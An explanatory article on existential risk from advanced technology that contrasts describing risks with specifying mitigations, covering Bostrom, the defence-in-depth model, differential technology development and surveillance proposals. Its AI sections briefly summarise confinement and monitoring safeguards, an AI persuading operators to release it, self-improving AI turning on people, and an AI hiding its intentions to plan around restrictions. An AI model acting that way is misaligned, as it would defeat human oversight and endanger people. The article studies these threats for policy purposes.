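# Reducing existential risk from advanced technology: proposed interventions, and why they are harder to specify than the risks

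## What is the difference between describing an existential risk and specifying a way to reduce it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and, more speculatively, self-replicating machines of molecular size. Researchers explain how such disasters could happen and propose ways to prevent them, but the two tasks call for different information. A good account of a danger can contain almost nothing that a legislature, laboratory or company could act on.

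### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable, where the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, where they die or permanently lose the chance of the life they want. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

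Bostrom adds probability as a further dimension, meaning the best current subjective estimate. He therefore counts the first detonation of an atomic bomb as an existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere and could not yet know that this was physically impossible.

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He groups these catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity becomes stuck: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Ord does not mean "humanity" to exclude the environment, other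 animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering risks of serious harm to people on a global scale from which recovery may be possible. Existential risk is its extreme case. The threshold for a global catastrophe is unclear. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, collect several proposals. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation proposed the loss of 10% of the world's population, and Kemp and colleagues raised this to 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed, on the highest estimate, 100 million people, or 5.4% of the population, which exceeds the threshold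 of 10 million deaths but falls below both percentage thresholds. Sundaram and Mani call the figures arbitrary and regard no definition as settled.

Philosophers also disagree about how to define existential catastrophe, and part of the disagreement affects what a protective measure would have to achieve. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) rejects defining it as extinction alone, because that would leave out a permanent totalitarian regime or a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. The definition would also have to specify "premature" extinction, since physics guarantees that humanity will end some day.

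"Potential" is also hard to define. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would destroy no potential, because the best future would remain possible. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On that reading, an action that improved the odds of overthrow would do a great deal of good, but it would not count as reducing existential risk under a definition limited to extinction. Greaves adds that even the badness of early extinction depends on contested views in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live.

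*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of literary and cultural criticism in the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a different complaint. It argues that Bostrom sets the threshold for existential risk needlessly high and so puts historical mass violence in a lesser category. Bostrom does write that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. Still, a field defined by the worst case may neglect disasters that fall just short of it. That is no reason to doubt that unrecoverable disasters are a distinct category.

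### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Bostrom's scheme classifies risks by how they end and leaves open how they come about. Much of the later literature fills that gap with a list of hazards, such as an asteroid, a virus or a superintelligent machine. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that such a list covers only part of a risk. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

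Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes them likely to fail. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and that weakness, or, more loosely, what lies within the hazard's reach. An earthquake endangers a town only if the town is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that strength. The formula has no obvious units, but it is useful as a reminder that if any one factor falls close to zero, the risk nearly disappears, even if the other two stay the same.

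This widens the choice of where to intervene. Sundaram and Mani describe research which found that volcanic eruptions well below the largest size could do global damage if they happened near clusters of shipping lanes and submarine cables. People can't stop an eruption, but they can move a cable or lay a second one. The vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list for a pandemic include public distrust of the authorities and greeting customs that involve close contact.

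Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come from being biological, such as the need for steady food, water and air, and law can do little about them. Others come from omission (no defence against asteroids), negligence (a world food supply that depends on a few staple crops) or intention. Their example of an intentional vulnerability is a nuclear force kept ready to launch on warning, whose owner accepts a higher risk of accident in exchange for deterrence. The origin matters when designing a measure, because correcting an omission requires somebody to build something, while removing an intentional vulnerability requires a state to give up something it values.

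Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has a limit. If a physics experiment could make the region around the Earth unfit for life, stronger institutions would not help, and only action on the hazard itself would reduce the risk.

### Describing, assessing and managing

Describing a risk means explaining what could go wrong and how. Assessing it means estimating how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how uncertain both estimates are. Managing it means deciding what to do about it.

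Engineered disease shows that describing a risk is different from assessing it. Bostrom describes a "doomsday virus" that a tyrant or terrorist might create, combining long latency with high virulence and mortality, but he doesn't estimate its probability. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 over the next century. Sundaram and Mani object that this estimate comes without an account of how a pandemic would cause extinction, or of what would have to fail along the way. Someone looking for a place to intervene needs that account more than the estimate, because an intervention has to block a particular step on the way to extinction.

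The distinction between assessing and managing risk comes from American chemical regulation. In the early 1980s, critics attacked federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, and some wanted to take risk assessment away from the agencies that wrote the rules. Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. Regulators came to call it the "Red Book".

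Its committee divided the assessment of a chemical into four steps:

- **Hazard identification** establishes whether the chemical causes a given illness.
- **Dose-response assessment** works out how the probability of illness changes with the amount of exposure.
- **Exposure assessment** measures or estimates how much contact people have with the chemical.
- **Risk characterisation** describes the resulting danger to people, including the uncertainty.

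The committee defined risk management as "weighing policy alternatives and selecting the most appropriate regulatory action". This means considering engineering data and social, economic and political concerns along with the scientific findings.

The committee wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and managing them, but it did not want the two housed in separate organisations. It wrote that assessors and managers need to talk to each other, and that a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs. The underlying problem was that scientists knew too little about the hazards, and reorganising agencies would not produce more data.

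The committee also treated assessment as partly a matter of policy. Assessors often have to infer the effect of a low dose from results at high doses, and the evidence may not show which mathematical model to use. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader policy choices of management. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes in its own history that it has built the report's principles into its practice ever since. The National Academies later extended the scheme beyond human health in *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*.

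The scheme only partly fits existential risk. A regulator who sets the limit for a solvent too high can see the resulting illnesses and lower the limit. Bostrom's central argument is that this kind of trial and error is impossible when the first error may leave no chance to correct it.

The 1983 wording also assumes that measures already exist. Exposure assessment covers exposure "before or after application of regulatory controls", but nobody can estimate exposure after a control until someone has specified the control. Risk management means selecting among alternatives. Bans, limits and warning labels are familiar alternatives for a chemical, but someone has to design the alternatives for an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system first.

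### What a specified measure states

A measure is specified when people who didn't design it could carry it out and others could later check whether it worked. That requires stating who acts, what they do, which causal step the action interrupts, when it applies and how to judge success.

The statement "an engineered pathogen could spread worldwide" describes a risk. It implies a series of events: somebody designs the organism, obtains the genetic material, assembles it and releases it, and then health systems fail to stop the spread. "Prevent misuse of synthetic DNA" is a goal for one part of that series. (Companies make synthetic DNA to order from sequences that customers send.) The goal describes a desired result, but people can't tell from it what they must do, and an inspector couldn't use it to decide whether someone was in breach.

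Imposing a duty on companies that sell DNA would turn the goal into a specific measure. The example below does not summarise any country's law.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act? | Every company that sells made-to-order DNA |
| Action | What must they do? | Compare each ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones, confirm who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and refuse orders that fail |
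| Causal step | Which link in the path does this break? | A would-be attacker obtains genetic material that he cannot make himself |
| Conditions | When does the duty apply? | Before shipment, for every order above a stated length, from customers at home or abroad |
| Test of success | How would anyone know that it works? | A regulator places disguised orders for listed sequences and publishes the share that companies refuse |

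Once the duty is stated in this form, its gaps are easy to find. An attacker could own a synthesis machine, divide an order among several sellers or use a sequence that isn't on the list. Accidents are a larger gap. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control pest mice produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A check on orders would probably have let their work proceed, since they had a legitimate purpose and did not foresee the result. The duty addresses only the hazard, not exposure or vulnerability. Its test is also limited, because a high rate of refusals would show that sellers obey the rule but not how far the chance of a pandemic had fallen.

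Most published proposals fall between stating a goal and specifying a measure, though this judgement is based on examples, not a count. Liu and colleagues cite two typical ones: "improve global vaccine synthesis and production capability" and "subsidize international technical AI safety research". The vaccine proposal has a clear causal step, since faster production shortens the time a disease spreads unchecked, but it doesn't specify who should act, how much improvement is needed or how to test whether it worked. The research subsidy implies that governments should pay, but doesn't specify which failure the research would prevent.

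Liu and colleagues have a different worry, that such proposals are too narrow. A government might adopt a simple technical fix as a symbolic act and then put off harder reforms. More precise wording would not remove that danger and might increase it by making the fix easier to adopt.

Bostrom's suggestions for preventing accidents with molecular machines come closer to a specification. For example, engineers could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, so that an escaped machine could not copy itself. This specifies both an action and the exact causal step it interrupts. Bostrom recognises that it might fail because states may put the technology to military use, and military aims may rule out the safest designs. The suggestion leaves out who would enforce the rule on a weapons programme and how they would inspect one.

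## What interventions have been proposed?

Researchers have published lists of interventions against existential risk since the early 2000s. Most entries are goals that don't specify who would do what to achieve them. A few come close to being specific measures.

### Bostrom's recommendations of 2002

Bostrom's paper defining existential risk ends with policy advice. He treats a lower risk of extinction as a global public good. Everyone benefits no matter who pays for it, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others.

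| Recommendation | Intended effect | Goal or specified measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the profile of existential risks | Research finds countermeasures, and an informed public can debate them | Goal |
| Build a framework for international action | States share the cost, and no country carries on alone with a technology that the others have restricted | Goal, with no institution, duty or penalty attached |
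| Stay ready for pre-emptive action | A state or coalition uses force, as a last resort, against a country developing a technology likely to destroy everyone | Partly specified, but nobody has the job of deciding when the conditions hold |
| Pursue differential technological development | Protective technologies arrive before the dangers they guard against | Goal until someone applies it to a named technology |
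| Fund programmes against particular risks | Surveys find asteroids early, a public watchdog orders outside review of hazardous physics experiments, and health services rehearse quarantine | The nearest to specified measures |

The most contentious proposal is pre-emptive force. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has built an assembler, a machine able to make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Other laboratories are close to building one too, and destructive self-copying machines are much easier to build than defences against them. He proposes that states limit and monitor the use of assemblers until defences are in place. They would first pressure any government that refused to join, and attack only if persuasion failed, with no more force than necessary. The case depends on a forecast that few people could check, and a government that wanted a war for other reasons could also produce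 such a forecast.

Bostrom also offers a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Some risk of extinction remains whatever people do, so every action has the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason for precaution. Maxipok does give a reason, but it only ranks actions that somebody has already proposed.

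### From 107 ideas to three

A later project, with funding from the Finnish foreign ministry, searched for proposals more systematically. For the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar and five colleagues gathered 107 ideas from their own brainstorming and sessions with other researchers. They used three ways of classifying interventions to check for overlooked areas.

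- **By timing.** Prevention makes the event less likely, or less likely to become existential. Response deals with its immediate impact. Endurance keeps people alive while conditions remain bad, and recovery helps the survivors to rebuild.
- **By breadth.** Some interventions address a single risk, as rules for climate engineering do, while others, such as stores of food and medicine, help against many. The authors expect governments to neglect the broad kind, because it needs cooperation between departments that normally work apart.
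- **By directness.** Dismantling a nuclear warhead lowers a risk directly. Training people in safe disarmament builds a capacity to lower it later, and has value only if somebody eventually uses that capacity.

The team removed duplicates, ideas of no concern to diplomats, ideas that only one actor could pursue, and ideas "too general to imply a clear course of action". Each member then independently scored the remaining ideas for difficulty, value and the resources already committed. The team chose seventeen ideas for closer study, narrowed these to six, and recommended three.

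Excluding general ideas is a rough test of whether a proposal is specified, but other filters removed some specific proposals. One of the seventeen would have required researchers who create potentially dangerous pathogens to cover the expected cost to society from their research budgets. This proposal names an actor, an action and a condition. The team called it plausible but dropped it because it was a matter for synthetic biologists and a recent American review of such research had closed. The team also dropped a prize for a cheap DNA sequencer to detect viruses, because the field already had enough money. An exercise in which one team would look for weaknesses in institutions and another would repair them faced the problem of classified information.

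Of the three ideas that survived, the plan for international pandemic exercises is the most fully specified. Officials from the World Health Organization, Interpol, the animal health authorities and the states party to the Biological Weapons Convention would work through an outbreak of a pathogen engineered to defeat standard countermeasures. They would find out which agreements and lines of communication were missing before they needed them. The Global Priorities Project cites a precedent from 2002, when the US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise had exposed poor preparation. This suggests that exercises can change spending, but the plan includes no test of whether participants have become better prepared.

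The second recommendation concerns research on solar radiation management, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles in the upper atmosphere. The method might limit extreme warming, but temperatures would jump if a thick layer of particles were in place and the programme stopped for more than a few months. The authors want diplomats to raise awareness of the policy issues and eventually to develop rules for research. This is a goal, as is the third recommendation, to build international attention through declarations, reports, training courses and perhaps a United Nations office. The authors concede that governments could adopt all of this and still get no tangible result.

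The proposal with the clearest terms, a World Bank fund for poor countries facing epidemics, received only a side note. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, large international sums did not arrive until October, when there were ten times as many cases as in July. To address that delay, the Bank announced a facility in 2016 with 500 million dollars of insurance, which paid out under conditions fixed in advance, and 50 to 100 million dollars in cash. It was clear who would act, what they would do, how that would help and what would trigger it. But the Ebola response and recovery had cost 7 billion dollars, so a fund of this size could be precisely designed and still have little effect on the largest epidemics.

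### Proposals for advanced AI

Diplomacy is a smaller part of the proposals for artificial intelligence. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015) surveys researchers' proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, and sorts them into three groups.

Social measures act on the people and institutions around the technology, for example through review boards for risky research, public money for safety work, legal liability or an outright ban. They are meant to slow dangerous projects or improve the incentives of those who run them. But they bind only those who accept them, so a country or company that refuses can gain an advantage.

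External constraints restrict what a system can do, whatever its goals. Developers might cut it off from networks, limit the questions people can ask it, or use other systems to monitor it. A confinement rule is fairly easy to specify, since an engineer can list the permitted channels and try to bypass the restrictions. But tighter confinement makes the system less useful, so its owners have a reason to loosen the rules. A very capable system might also find a gap in the rules or persuade an operator to let it out.

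Internal constraints are design features meant to make a system behave safely even if nothing held it back. Suggestions include building in ethical rules, having the machine learn human values, and creating an "oracle" that only answers questions. Most of these were research goals when the survey appeared. "Give the system human values" describes the desired result, but an inspector would need a way to tell whether a given machine had them. The safeguards AI developers now use, covered in a later section, draw on all three groups.

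### Three defence layers

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a model for dividing a budget among the proposals. It describes three layers of defence that a process must pass before it can kill everyone.

1. **Prevention** stops the catastrophe from starting.
2. **Response** stops it from growing to a global scale.
3. **Resilience** allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover.

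How a risk gets through each layer suggests what kind of measure could stop it. At the first layer, the model separates natural events from harms that people cause, and classifies those harms by how many people take part and whether they foresee or intend the damage. Better safety routines can prevent an accident, but they do little against an attacker. The second layer concerns how the damage grows. A pandemic spreads through many small steps, which gives people many chances to interrupt it. A nuclear war can grow through a few orders passed down a chain of command, so that chain is the place to intervene. The third layer concerns how the harm reaches the last survivors.

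| Example | Why prevention fails | Why response fails | Why resilience fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | A small group intends the harm | The disease spreads by itself | Travellers carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | No human activity is involved | The damage is global at once | Crops fail for years |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | A known kind of accident happens | A few decisions release vast force | Smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail |
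| An AI system improves itself rapidly and turns on people | Its developers did not foresee the harm | One technical step greatly increases its power | It deliberately seeks out survivors |

For harms that spread step by step, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, a fast response, and plans that the disaster itself cannot disable, such as a plan for a power cut that is not stored only on a computer. They acknowledge that their classification helps to find policies but not to get them carried out. It falls short of a specified measure because it identifies the causal step but not who should act.

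The arithmetic is simple. Let *c* be the probability that a given risk gets past prevention within some period, such as this century. Let *g* be the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from that risk is:

p = c × g × e

If prevention fails with probability 0.1, response with 0.2 and resilience with 0.1, then the probability that all three fail is p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p to 0.001.

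The same absolute reduction lowers the total more when it is made to a smaller failure rate. Cutting the failure rate of prevention from 0.1 to 0.05 brings the total down to 0.001, while cutting the failure rate of response from 0.2 to 0.15 brings it down only to 0.0015. A planner should therefore ask which failure rate would cost the least to halve.

The case for spreading the budget across layers is that each further improvement in a layer tends to cost more than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that in every layer the first halving of the risk costs 1 million dollars, the second 2 million and the third 4 million. With 3 million dollars, a planner who spends everything on prevention buys two halvings and reduces the risk from 0.002 to 0.0005. A planner who spends 1 million on each of the three layers buys three halvings and reduces it to 0.00025. With 7 million dollars, spending on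 a single layer buys three halvings, while spreading the money buys five.

The conclusion depends on the size of the budget. If the first halving costs 1 million dollars in prevention and 3 million in each of the other layers, a planner with 1 million should spend it all on prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore say that defence in depth tends to be best only when the budget is relatively large. They also note that spending on some layers may achieve almost nothing. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, the damage is almost certain to become global and little can reduce that chance, so money for that risk should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

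The model covers only extinction. A government that also wants to save the people alive today would favour prevention more, because if only resilience stops a catastrophe from causing extinction, a large part of humanity has already died.

#### When the layers fail together

Multiplication gives the right answer only if *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. The failure rate for response has to be the rate in situations where prevention has already failed, which may be much higher than the average. A war, for example, could make an attack with a virus more likely, break up medical cooperation and empty the food stores, all at once.

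An invented example shows how much this can matter. In it, the world spends 90% of its time in ordinary conditions and 10% in a severe crisis, and the average failure rates are the same as before.

| | Ordinary conditions | Crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Response fails if tested | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| Resilience fails if tested | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
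| All three fail | 0.0004 | 0.197 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.002, as before, but the true figure is 0.02, ten times as high. Almost all of the danger comes from the crisis years. Prevention fails with probability 0.1. When it does, response fails with probability about 0.43, and when both have failed, resilience fails with probability about 0.47. An analyst who estimated each layer separately, from its usual performance, would miss most of the risk.

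Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of risk factors, which are conditions that weaken several defences without threatening extinction themselves. Their examples include regional wars, poor global governance and growing economic interdependence. They illustrate the idea on a small scale with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the airport was so congested that aircraft could not use the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. In the invented example above, halving the time the world spends in crisis would nearly halve the risk of extinction.

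Defences can also interfere with one another. Travel restrictions in a pandemic slow the spread of disease but may also delay research on a treatment. The model does not cover such interactions or how to divide money between different risks. The paper leaves open whether the next dollar would do the most good against a single risk, a group of risks or an underlying risk factor.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

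Differential technological development means trying to develop defences before the dangerous technologies they protect against. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 because he doubted that bans would hold. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, at least if production needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance ahead of biological weapons, and defences against molecular machines to be in place before many states could build such machines.

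Shortening the gap between the arrival of a dangerous technology and an effective defence reduces the total risk. Suppose the technology arrives in year 10, the defence arrives in year 15, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% in each year between. The total risk over those five years is about 5%. Bringing the defence forward by three years cuts it to about 2%. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years has the same effect, but only if the delay doesn't also hold up the defence. The two often come from the same laboratories and use the same methods, so a general slowdown in biology could postpone both and leave the gap unchanged.

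*Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for people who fund or regulate research. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect against its effects, and substitutes provide its benefits with less risk. Low-emission energy is a substitute that governments already favour. The principle works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

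Foresight is the harder requirement. Bostrom himself argued in 2002 that superintelligence, meaning machine intellect far beyond human level, should come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology and they would have to face superintelligence at some point anyway. Anyone who now considers AI the larger danger would follow the same principle but fund work towards the reverse order.

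Differential technological development is a general goal that becomes a specific intervention when a particular funder commits money to a particular device. The Global Priorities Project considered and rejected one such intervention, a sequencer prize.

### Surveillance and global governance

Changing the order in which technologies are invented helps only if a defence is possible. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if there were no defence against some technology. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

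Bostrom's main illustration begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep silent without telling them the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, people would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The police could not have collected all the world's glass either.

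The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems of global coordination when vital national interests are at stake.
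- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

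Two of Bostrom's proposed remedies correspond to the first two features. Stronger preventive policing would stop the lone attacker. Stronger global governance would deal with cases in which states do the damage, for instance because a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom writes that civilisation would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to handle inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction. In some scenarios, the system would have to exist before the invention did. In one version he describes, everybody wears a device that records sound and video, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials review whatever it flags.

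The proposed action and the way it would reduce risk are unusually clear for a proposal of this size. The missing details are who would run the system, who could switch it off, and how anyone would know it had worked, since most people would expect a year without a catastrophe even if the system didn't exist. Bostrom's narrower suggestions are closer to fully specified measures, but they would protect against only a limited set of dangers. They include background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, licences for amateur genetic engineers, and a requirement that customers order synthetic DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying machines to make it themselves.

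Worldwide surveillance might also create an existential risk. The Global Priorities Project lists global totalitarianism among the leading existential risks, because a regime with no outside rivals could last a very long time and better monitoring would help it keep control. It adds that a long future under an especially brutal regime could arguably be worse than extinction. Bostrom accepts that his argument gives only one consideration in favour of surveillance and does not settle whether the world should have more of it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction so much easier and stresses the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, because the case for worldwide surveillance rests mainly on the premise that destructive power is becoming easier to obtain.

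### Who chooses the measures

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp question whether the people who make such proposals should have so much influence over them. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk and leads it to recommend dangerous mitigation strategies. They trace the approach to three beliefs:

- Technologically enhanced successors to present-day humans could live much better lives (transhumanism).
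- The right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being (total utilitarianism).
- The effects of an action on the far future can outweigh its effects on people alive now (strong longtermism).

On this view, a small reduction in existential risk could justify almost any present sacrifice, even exceptional actions that most people would reject.

Cremer and Kemp say that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view can be correct, but they argue that under moral uncertainty it is risky to rely on one unusual view when a decision affects everyone.

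They also object to the concentration of money and access. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that a Facebook co-founder helped set up, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021. Researchers in the field advise governments, and a United Nations report has taken up their ideas.

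In a later book version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that the field's advice does net harm. They also criticise the dominant approach for technological determinism, the belief that people cannot really stop technology from following its course. That criticism applies directly to differential technological development, which starts from doubt about bans. Someone who thinks societies can refuse a technology will see less need to rush to develop a defence against it, and even less need to monitor the whole population.

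The complaint that the field prefers technical fixes is only partly fair to the proposals in this section. All three of the Global Priorities Project's final recommendations concern institutions, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count bad governance among the main risk factors. The complaint fits the survey of AI proposals better, since two of its three groups are engineering proposals.

Bostrom's case for surveillance also depends less on the far future than the critique suggests. His threshold is the death of 15% of the world's population, and preventing that would justify drastic action even to someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. This reply does not answer the objection about power. Whoever controlled the surveillance system would control everyone else, whatever moral theory had justified it, and Bostrom's caution about the hypothesis does not give citizens a way to hold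 the controllers to account.

Cremer and Kemp recommend a wider range of researchers and methods, and public deliberation on the policies the field proposes. These are also goals, and they face two difficulties. People not yet born would receive most of the benefit of lower existential risk, but they have no vote. Some dangers also can't be debated fully in public without spreading the knowledge that makes them dangerous, which was Szilard's problem. Most of the ideas that Farquhar's team shortlisted, such as stockpiles, training courses or a forecasting body, could be debated publicly without that risk. The team consulted more than 50 researchers and policymakers but scored the ideas itself. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could score the same list after hearing from the same experts, and comparing the two rankings would show how much the choice of measures depends on who makes it.

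## Why is a mitigation harder to specify than a risk is to describe?

Most of the proposed interventions are goals without a method for reaching them, perhaps only because the people who proposed them left the details to others. Mitigations may also be inherently harder to specify than risks are to describe. A researcher can describe a disaster convincingly in a paragraph, but can rarely do the same for a way to prevent it. Several separate arguments support this second explanation, some better than others. Some of them imply that a risk is just as hard to describe as a way to prevent it.

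### One path against every path

Describing a risk takes only one plausible path to disaster, but a complete defence has to cover every path. For example, someone could start a pandemic by stealing a virus from a laboratory. A better lock on that laboratory would not prevent a theft from another one, or stop someone from building the virus from mail-order DNA.

Suppose a catastrophe could come about in ten independent ways, and a defender blocks each one with 90% reliability. The probability that all ten blocks hold is:

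0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

To raise that figure from 35% to 90%, the defender would have to make each block about 99% reliable. Even then, an eleventh path that nobody had thought of would have no block.

The 35% figure is the chance that every block would hold if all ten were tested. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is higher if some paths are never tried. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody tries any given path. Without defences, the probability that at least one path leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With the blocks in place, each path has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe (10% × 10%), and the total falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. The blocks remove about 85% of the risk, even though at least one would probably fail if all ten were tested. A defence therefore has to cover every path only if the aim is to bring the risk close to zero, as it often is with extinction.

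Paths may also share a step. If all ten ways of building a weapon require the same scarce material, a single control that is 90% reliable at blocking access to it protects against all ten with the same reliability. Nuclear weapons are close to this case because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Independent defences along the same path also help, as in the defence-layer model. If each path has two defences that each stop 90% of attempts, together they stop 99%, and the probability that all ten paths stay closed rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

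Mitigations are harder to specify for some AI risks than for others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps a path from hazard to harm for each of six risks and marks where measures could be applied. The path to a sudden loss of control depends entirely on a superintelligent system existing, so Chin places measures mainly before that point, such as halting development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research. In the path to a gradual loss of control, AI displaces human workers until people can no longer afford what they need. That path starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want, so a regulator has no early step to block. Chin expects much of the mitigation to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs.

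### Defences against people and against asteroids

People can study a defence and look for a way around it. Suppose there are again ten paths, but nine have blocks that are 99% reliable and one has a block that is only 50% reliable. A hazard that takes a path at random gets through about 6% of the time. An attacker who knows which block is weak gets through half the time, and strengthening the other nine doesn't change that.

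People also adapt without meaning any harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives the example of fuel-efficient cars. Each mile costs less, so people drive more, and the extra driving cancels up to a third of the fuel savings. The article adds that research advances easily got around legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, because a fixed rule can miss a small change in technique.

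A capable AI system that recognised its restrictions and planned around them could pose the same problem as a human attacker. Chin compares a sudden loss of control with the Chilean coup of 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% only six months earlier, but this did little to protect it when the armed forces turned against it. The analogy is loose, since people planned and carried out the coup, but it illustrates why a measure that waits for a warning sign may fail against an opponent that hides its intentions.

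A defence that attackers can avoid can still reduce the risk, because an attacker who has to abandon an easy path for a difficult one may give up or make a mistake. But the defender can no longer predict the reduction from the defence's past performance.

Mitigation is easier to specify for asteroids, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit and predict its position decades ahead, and detecting it does not change its course. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half of them by then, but the target was clear enough that anyone could measure the shortfall.

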